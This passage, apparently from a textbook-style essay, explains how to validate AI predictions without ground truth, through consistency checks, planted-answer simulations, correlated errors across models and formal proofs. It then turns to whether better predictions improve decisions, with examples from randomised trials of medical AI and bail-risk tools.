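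A broken rule proves that the model has made an error, but doesn't show which answer is wrong. Counting the violations gives a minimum error rate. If a model breaks a rule on 20 of 100 separate pairs of questions, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong. The true number could be much higher, because both answers in a consistent pair may be wrong. For probabilities, the rule also gives a minimum size for the error. If a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing, these add up to 120%, so at least one of them is off by 10 points or more.

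### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. The engine rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say whether its rating of a particular position is correct, although anyone can see whether it wins a game. The table shows how often its rating changed when it should have stayed the same.

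| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

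The large failures are rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because it gave White a chance to checkmate. The first row is weak evidence about ordinary play, since the researchers generated those positions at random and boards without pawns are rare in master games. Very small changes after a recommended move are normal, because the result becomes more certain as a game goes on.

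Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. An algorithm that gradually altered positions to make the engine's evaluations less consistent found changes of over 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. This kind of search helps developers find the worst errors, but the 0.09% figure can't be used to estimate how often the engine errs, because the algorithm was designed to find errors.

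An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four tests, so passing them does not prove that a rating is correct.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events still years away. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation means that the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The last column shows the results when the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

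| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Running totals, such as how many people have climbed Everest, never fall, and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

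Chance variation between runs explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked a question four times in the same words, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it. The new instructions nearly eliminated violations of the first rule but did not help with the others. The apparent worsening on Bayes' rule amounts to five of 51 sets of questions, so it may be due to chance.

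To test bail decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo short descriptions of 1,560 real defendants. They also wrote ten versions of each description with a better or worse criminal record and everything else unchanged. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original defendant but granted it when the record was worse. We can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision. But a model that refused everyone bail would never make this error, so the other 95% of cases are not evidence of good decisions.

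### Newer forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested later models on ten rules. They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, and will buy or sell a bet on either one for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. A trader can sell the forecaster both bets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making a profit of at least 20 cents.

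Their exact formula penalizes contradictions more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the total is off from 100% by 10 points and the penalty is about 0.01. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is again off by 10 points, but the penalty is about 0.057. This makes sense for rare events, because people prepare very differently for a disaster with an 11% chance than for one with a 1% chance.

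Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, gave inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite in 58% of cases on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions from news articles. These rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because they count any violation at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, a much stricter threshold than the one used for GPT-4. The models tested date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

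They also used questions with known outcomes to check whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared error of the probabilities. The most informative rule was that the chance of $A$, multiplied by the chance of $B$ if $A$ happens, should equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate.

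These correlations come from a small group of models, and they arise partly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Making a model more consistent may therefore not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove contradictions under a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts broke that rule less often, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

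A forecaster can pass some consistency checks and still be useless. One that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself about opposites or reworded questions. It fails the rule that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it gives 0.5. Testers should therefore use several rules and keep some of them out of training, as they would with test cases. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks that people can run on a forecaster now, using questions that will be settled by 2028.

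### When the rule itself is wrong

A violation proves an error only if the rule is valid and the tester compares the outputs correctly. Reworded questions sometimes differ slightly in meaning, and two correct translations may use different words.

*Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examined five methods that test translation programs in this way. One method, Purity, checks that a program translates a phrase the same way alone and within a sentence. In a test of Google Translate from English to Chinese, 88.2% of Purity's false alarms came from treating synonyms as errors. Another method, SIT, replaces one word in a sentence and checks that the translation keeps the same grammatical structure. In one case, the program translated the unchanged words "taking down listing" as "removed from shelves" in one sentence and "delete list"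 in the other, but SIT missed the error because the translations had similar enough structures. A tester who wants to report violations as proven errors should have a person read at least a sample of them.

### Planted answers

Researchers can also create data with a hidden structure they chose and check whether the model recovers it. The random-label experiment described earlier was a simple case in which the designers made sure there was nothing to predict.

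*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) provides a much larger example. It presents a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be divided. The model learns from their choices in dilemmas how much weight they give to seven ethical criteria. Nobody can look up a real person's weights, or directly check the model's estimates of them.

Nowak therefore set the right answers in advance by defining eight moral types, each with its own weights, and five regions with different mixes of the types. They also included biases, such as some people's preference for members of their own group. A program then simulated 5.6 million sessions and 104 million responses from this population. The model learned from the responses without access to the weights behind them.

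The model passed all 16 checks that Nowak had set in advance. It ranked the seven criteria in the right order. Its grouping of people into moral types scored 0.671, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The pass mark for that check was only 0.25, so a pass alone is little evidence of accurate grouping. Nowak also reports that two checks were weaker than their titles suggested. One accepted a wider range of completion rates than the design target, and the actual rate passed despite falling outside the target.

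AllotNet includes a planner that divides a budget among households. It achieved 99.4% of the benefit of a planner given the true effects of aid in the simulation. That result would mean nothing if dividing the money equally worked just as well, so Nowak had confirmed before training that the planner given the true effects produced at least 1.3 times the benefit of an equal split.

Any such test can mislead, because the simulation may not resemble reality. AllotNet's simulated people chose by adding up weighted criteria and some random noise, which is also how the core of the model assumes people choose. The simulation also had eight moral types, matching the model's eight sets of weights. Real people might give priority to households that are both hungry and homeless, but not to those with only one of these problems. A model that adds up weighted criteria would raise a household's priority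 for each problem separately, and a simulation built on weighted sums could not expose the mistake.

The model also had an unrealistic amount of data, about 98 million usable choices, while Nowak expects the real study to provide several thousand for each group of participants. Recovering the weights from 98 million choices is weak evidence that the model could recover them from several thousand. Nowak had not trained the model on any real data, and acknowledges that the checks provide no evidence about human values or the effects of real aid.

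Failing a planted test would have been more informative, because if a model cannot find the kind of structure it assumes in ideal data, there is little reason to trust it on real data. Researchers can also make the simulation gradually less ideal to find out where a method stops working. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) does this with artificial languages of up to ten words. The researchers secretly chose the correct translation from each language and varied how closely the relations between its words matched those in the target language. They could then measure how much the two languages must have in common for a program to find the right translation.

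### Shuffling an animal's conversation

Translations of real animal calls are much harder to validate, because nobody can supply a correct translation to compare them with. A translator based on a language model might produce fluent English that is unrelated to a whale's calls. This already happens with human languages that have little written text online. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) shows three fluent translations of the same passage in Santali, a language of India. One is about a religion, another about a railway line, and the third about children among wild animals. At most one can be right, and a reader who doesn't know Santali cannot tell which, if any, it is.

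They propose a test with three steps:

1. Divide a conversation into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Translate each turn separately, so that the translator cannot use the other turns to invent a coherent story.
3. Ask a language model whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or shuffled.

The score is the share of comparisons in which the original order wins. Three turns can be arranged in five other orders, so if the original beats four of them, the score is 0.8. A translator that invents each turn should score about 0.5 on average, because its turns would follow from one another only by chance.

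A score reliably above 0.5 is therefore evidence that the translator has picked up something real in the calls. A score of 0.5 is much weaker evidence that it has failed. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeatedly call out to ask where the others are. Even a perfect translation of these calls would make as much sense in any order, so it would score 0.5.

A high score does not show that the words are right. If a translator always wrote "fish" where the whales meant "squid", the conversation would be just as coherent. The test is also valid only if nothing except meaning reveals the order. If recordings became noisier as a boat approached and the translator turned noise into words of farewell, the original order would look more sensible for a reason unrelated to what the whales meant.

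Paradise and colleagues checked whether the score tracks translation quality by trying the test where correct translations exist. They used 15 OpenAI models to translate Wikipedia articles from languages with little online text, as well as from ten artificial languages designed to be unlike human ones. The shuffling scores correlated highly with ordinary scores based on reference translations. This supports the method for languages whose sentences build on one another, but nobody knows whether whale calls do. The method's main practical advantage is that researchers don't have to play sounds to the animals and watch their reactions, which can disturb them.

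### Agreement between models

People tend to trust an answer more when two models give it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $r$ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept, which they call *false agreement*, is

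$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is what we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, that overlap rises to about 2.5%. It can be at most 5%, which happens when the worse model accepts every false claim that the better one does.

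Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

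Two models can easily share more wrong answers than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to choose the same ones. Whatever the reason, if both models give the same wrong answer, using one to check the other will not reveal the error.

Agreement between models can still help people choose which answers to check. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, but the answer key had a different one. The key may be wrong on some of these questions, but the models may also share mistakes. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore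 use unanimity only to decide which questions a person should review first.

### Does it help to use a different kind of model?

Many people try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from a different model family, for example using Llama to check Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 models from five families on five datasets. They read each model's verdict with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

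With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for models of different families, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The pairs from different families happened to include some less accurate models, but leaving these out did not reveal a large benefit from using different families. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

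The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces false agreement to 6.8%. Someone choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before who made it.

### The consistency floor

People can only calculate the error rates and correlation in the formula if they know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without this knowledge, that two models share some errors. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The fraction of pairs in which this happens is called the *consistency floor*,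 because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. Anyone can count the 6 contradictions without knowing which claims are true. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which someone who doesn't know the answers can't distinguish from agreement on the truth.

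No analysis of the verdicts alone can reveal those 4 errors. If we swapped which claim in a pair was true, the models' verdicts would stay the same, but a shared error would become a shared correct answer. To distinguish shared errors from shared correct answers, we need information from outside the verdicts, such as an expert's answers to some of the questions.

The floor also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. A model trained to accept exactly one claim in each pair will never accept both, so the floor will be zero no matter how many errors the model shares with another. A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models rarely share mistakes. In the experiments, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their ordinary answers, depending on the dataset.

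### When consensus tracks accuracy

Agreement sometimes works very well. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) asked Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini to read eye charts made up of the letter E facing left, right, up or down. They tested each model in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and accuracy across the eight combinations ranged from 43.0% to 97.0%.

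The researchers then took the most common answer for each letter as the consensus and scored every combination against it. These scores had a 0.998 correlation with true accuracy, so someone without the answer key could have ranked the models almost perfectly. GPT in fast mode agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of letters and was right on 97.0%, while Gemini in fast mode agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%.

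This worked because the most common answer was usually right. Each model's answers also counted towards the consensus, which made the match look slightly better than it was. The correlation is based on only eight combinations and one simple task.

The result would have been very different if most of the models had shared a bias. Suppose three of four models read every E as facing right, and the fourth reads every E correctly. If the letters face each of the four directions equally often, the consensus is correct 25% of the time. The three biased models always agree with it, while the perfect model agrees only 25% of the time and looks by far the worst. Grok and Gemini had a mild form of this bias, since they tended to answer "right" when they misread a letter.

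A model's agreement with itself was much less informative. On charts where every letter faced the same way, Gemini in fast mode gave the same answer for the whole chart 96% of the time, but its overall accuracy was only 43.0%. It had repeated the same mistake for every letter. Before relying on consensus, it is worth having a person check a small random sample, including some cases where all the models agree.

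### Outputs that carry their own proof

Some outputs are hard to find but easy to verify. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the model or knowing how it found them. Other outputs prove only part of what people want to know. A 412-kilometre delivery route proves that the shortest route is at most 412 kilometres, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one.

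Mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean can work in the same way. A small program checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on whether anyone can follow all of it. Cook points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that few mathematicians wrote such proofs until recently because it was extremely tedious. AI has made them much easier to produce.

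The checker proves that the formal statement is true. People must still judge whether that statement means what they think it means. The 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, show how much can depend on one term. The equations are

$$\partial_t u + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

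In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that this can happen to a fluid under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's statement, reposted on the discussion site Tildes, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite. According to a copy of the project's page on CodeKK, the two formal theorems are alternatives C and D in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, which allow an outside force. The theorems therefore settle the prize problem.

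They do not show that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. If we remove the force from OpenAI's example, the fluid stays at rest forever. The mathematician Terence Tao's blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* had treated blowup with and without a force as separate goals. Blowup without a force is the stronger theorem because zero counts as a smooth force, so proving it also answers the question that allows a force. The CodeKK page also lists a theorem about blowup without a force, but for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. A reader who saw only "fluid blowup, verified in Lean" could not tell which equations the theorem is about, or whether it allows an outside force.

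A small omission from the formal statement can make a theorem worthless. Suppose the statement did not require the force to remain smooth. Someone could then write down any flow whose speed becomes infinite after one second, and define $f$ as the force that makes the flow satisfy the equation. The force would become infinite too, so the result would be unsurprising, but the checker would still accept a correct proof of it.

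Someone who wants to rely on a formal proof should read the final theorem and every definition it uses, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it requires an expert who knows what the theorem ought to say. Testing the definitions on simple cases also helps. For example, a definition of "smooth solution" should include a fluid at rest with no force acting on it.

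Few predictions can come with such a proof. A program can come with a proof that it will sort any list correctly, because the result follows from the program's instructions. No one can derive next week's hospital admissions from what is already known, so a hospital still has to compare its forecasts with actual admissions.

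## Whether better predictions lead to better decisions

A perfect forecast of next week's admissions helps a hospital only if the hospital can act on it, for example by calling in more nurses. Predictions can also do harm if people respond to them in ways that make outcomes worse, or if the model makes few errors but most of them are serious. Low error on a held-out test does not rule out any of these problems.

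### Self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 200 seriously ill patients as likely to die. If doctors treat everyone, 40 of the flagged patients survive, but only 20 of them would survive without treatment. Of the other 100 patients, 70 survive either way. Because of the flags, the doctors decide that treating the flagged patients is futile and stop treating them.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors stop treating flagged patients |
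|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who die | 60 | 80 |
| Flagged patients who survive | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who die | 30 | 30 |
| Other patients who survive | 70 | 70 |
| Correct predictions | 130 (65%) | 150 (75%) |
| Total deaths | 90 | 110 |

The model's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points because 20 patients die who would have survived with treatment. Its AUC also rises, from about 0.65 to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only these figures would conclude that the model was working better.

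This is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, as defined in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023). Using the model makes outcomes worse for a group of patients, but its AUC stays the same or rises. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit most, which widens the difference in survival that the model predicted.

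A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose doctors at the hospital had been treating none of the 200 patients, and began treating the flagged ones because of the model. Accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%, but 20 more patients would survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could partly explain a low AUC in a hospital already using a model, such as the one Wong and colleagues measured for Epic's sepsis model.

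To interpret a change in AUC, a hospital needs to know whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
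| Doctors treated no one | They treat only patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only patients at high predicted risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only patients at high predicted risk | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the first example. If the model gave flagged patients a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive, something has changed. But the hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new data. The retrained model would give these patients a 20% chance, pass the next calibration check, and make treatment look even more futile.

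Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simple case, a model that is calibrated before and after doctors start using it cannot have improved treatment. It can stay calibrated only if doctors treat the same patients as before, or if treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed.

A self-fulfilling prediction can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the technology improved enough to save some excluded patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would limit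 the distortion but would not reveal how the excluded patients would have done with treatment.

### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

The doctors in the first example needed to know how much treatment would help, but the model told them only how likely patients were to die. Write $Y_1$ for a patient's outcome with treatment and $Y_0$ for the outcome without it, where 1 means survival. The average benefit for patients with record $x$ is

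$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x]$$

For the flagged patients this is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and for the others it is 0. An ordinary predictor estimates the average outcome under whatever care similar patients received in the past, rather than either figure.

Suppose a clinic can offer extra support to 100 people and must choose between two groups. Support would lower the risk of a hospital stay from 60% to 58% in the first group, and from 30% to 15% in the second. It would therefore prevent 2 hospital stays in the first group and 15 in the second. If the clinic chooses the group at higher risk, a more accurate risk model would only make it more confident in the worse choice.

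*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who is likely to drop out because they plan to move to another city. Support that helps struggling students would do little for this one. The paper also describes a model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors often sent them to intensive care. The prediction was right under that policy, but using it to justify giving these patients less care would have been dangerous.

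Researchers can train models to estimate $\tau(x)$ directly, but they need data on similar people who did and did not get the treatment, preferably with the treatment assigned at random. Most existing records do not provide such data.

### When errors have unequal costs

A less accurate model can be much better for patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and missing one case does as much harm as 20 needless biopsies. A model that flags nobody classifies 95% of patients correctly, but its 50 missed cases do as much harm as 1,000 needless biopsies. Another model flags 200 patients, including 45 of the 50 with cancer. It classifies only 84% of patients correctly, but its 155 false alarms and 5 missed cases do as much harm as 155 + 5 × 20 = 255 needless biopsies.

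If a model gives calibrated probabilities, the costs also determine when to act. Let $a$ be the cost of a needless biopsy and $m$ the cost of a missed cancer. A biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of cancer exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+m}$$

Here that is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A doctor who waited until cancer was more likely than not would miss many cases worth investigating.

### What randomised trials have found

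In a randomised trial, researchers provide a predictor for a random selection of cases or decision-makers, then compare people's outcomes with and without it. Some predictors have done well in such trials.

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and the AI also helped them detect cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the trial's earlier results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives.

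*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI-supported screening was at most 20% higher, and they did. The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a ratio of 1 is well within the confidence interval.

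The share of cancers that screening detected rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. But screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. The European panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up could show whether finding them prevents deaths. Even if it does not, screening with AI saves radiologists a great deal of time without missing more cancers by the trial's standard.

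The British LungIMPACT trial had a disappointing result. Its AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays for radiologists to read first, in the hope of diagnosing lung cancer sooner. The trial covered five NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. Carey reports in *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* that researchers had randomised nearly 72,000 X-rays by about a month before recruitment closed.

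Radiologists reported chest X-rays in 34 hours with AI prioritisation and 47 hours without it, according to thesynthesisai's *The Bottleneck*. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026), and the stage of cancer at diagnosis was also similar. For the 558 patients with lung cancer, diagnosis took 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

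Thirteen hours is about 1% of 53 days, so even a perfect tool for reordering X-rays could hardly have shortened the wait. Nick Woznitza, the lead author, blames the wait on later steps, such as telling the patient and arranging the scan and clinic appointment. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays in this setting. The trial did not test whether AI can help radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise miss.

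Better decisions do not always produce measurably better outcomes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a trial in which a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

Judges deciding bail may ignore a prediction or follow it in the wrong cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the method described earlier to compare judges' decisions with and without a recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

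When the judge did not see the recommendation, their decision differed from it in just over 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. These are interim results, so the final analysis may differ.

Following the recommendation in every case would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime. Whether this makes the judge better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a release followed by a new crime. The data favour the judge if the needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. At lower ratios they are inconclusive, and they do not favour the PSA at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

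### What a trial adds, and what it costs

A trial estimates something that a held-out test cannot, the difference in outcomes from using the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{with the model}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{without the model}]$$

The difference in outcomes between randomly assigned groups reflects everything that happens after the prediction, including whether staff read and believe it, what they do, and whether that helps. Random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. If a hospital instead compared deaths before and after introducing a model, a new drug or a mild winter might explain the change.

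Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning access to the model by caregiver rather than by patient. Doctors who use a model for some patients may learn habits from it that affect how they treat the others, which would make the two groups of patients look more alike. In Dane County the same judge decided cases with and without the score, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that seeing it in one case did not affect the judge's decisions in later ones.

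Trials can be expensive, especially when the outcome is rare. If AI really reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would need about 590,000 women in each group. That is more than ten times the size of MASAI. A smaller trial could measure how many cancers screening detects, but the detection rate is further from what patients care about.

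Trials also take time. MASAI finished recruiting in December 2022, but its final results didn't appear until January 2026, partly because the researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. MASAI used version 1.7 of a commercial model, which had changed by then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but there was almost no difference for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%).

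Such a comparison gives some reason to expect that the trial's results still hold, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The problem is worse for models that developers update continuously, which Hatherley distinguishes from those they update occasionally. By the end of a trial, the hospital may no longer be using any version that the trial tested.

A trial's result also depends on the setting. MASAI compared AI with double reading, so the effect could differ in a programme that uses only one radiologist per mammogram. LungIMPACT's AI might help more in a hospital where most of the delay comes from waiting for X-ray reports.

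### Silent running and staged release

Hospitals can find many problems before they risk a trial by using *silent running*, in which a model makes predictions on live cases but the staff who make decisions do not see them. *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club* (2026) describes a 12-month silent trial by Storey and colleagues, in which a commercial model sorted 63,083 chest X-rays from five NHS hospitals into normal and abnormal without affecting anyone's care.

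Silent running tests the model on current patients, equipment and records, so it can reveal distribution shift or inputs that arrive too late. It can also show how many alerts staff would receive, and how many would come before doctors had acted. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they cannot influence the outcomes, but this also means that silent running cannot show what will happen once people see them. In the example with 200 patients, a silent run would have measured 65% accuracy but given no sign that doctors would stop treating the flagged patients.

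The next step is often a staged release, in which a few staff or sites use the model before others do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest xray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals* describes a similarly cautious introduction. Researchers first compared the AI with an experienced radiologist on 1,000 emergency chest X-rays. After introducing it, they compared five months of use with the same months a year earlier. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% to 4.2% of X-rays, while the use of CT scans hardly changed. Some other change between the two years might explain the drop, and fewer referrals are an improvement only if doctors still refer the patients who need it.

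A hospital group that cannot install a model everywhere at once can get stronger evidence of whether it helps by randomizing the order in which hospitals receive it. Hospitals still waiting then serve as a comparison for those that have started. After the rollout, the group can also withhold the model from a small random share of cases, where this is ethical, to check whether later versions still help. In either case, the group should track treatments and patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

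### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think the problems are more fundamental than poor testing. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, loans and child-protection investigations.

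They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may not match the real aim, as when a health system predicts cost in place of need.
- The people a model is used on may differ from those in its training data.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
- Error rates can differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the model can fully fix.
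- People need explanations and a way to appeal, which reduces the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

A proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient was expected to live after a transplant was defeated partly because it would have given people with kidney disease less reason to protect their kidneys. Patients whose kidneys failed while they were young would have had a better chance of a transplant.

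Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, so developers should have to show that they have overcome these problems before anyone uses the systems. They found some evidence of every problem in every case they studied, but the strength of that evidence varied. All seven judgments about a life-insurance tool rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy. They also accept that higher stakes require more justification, so a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs much less than a court.

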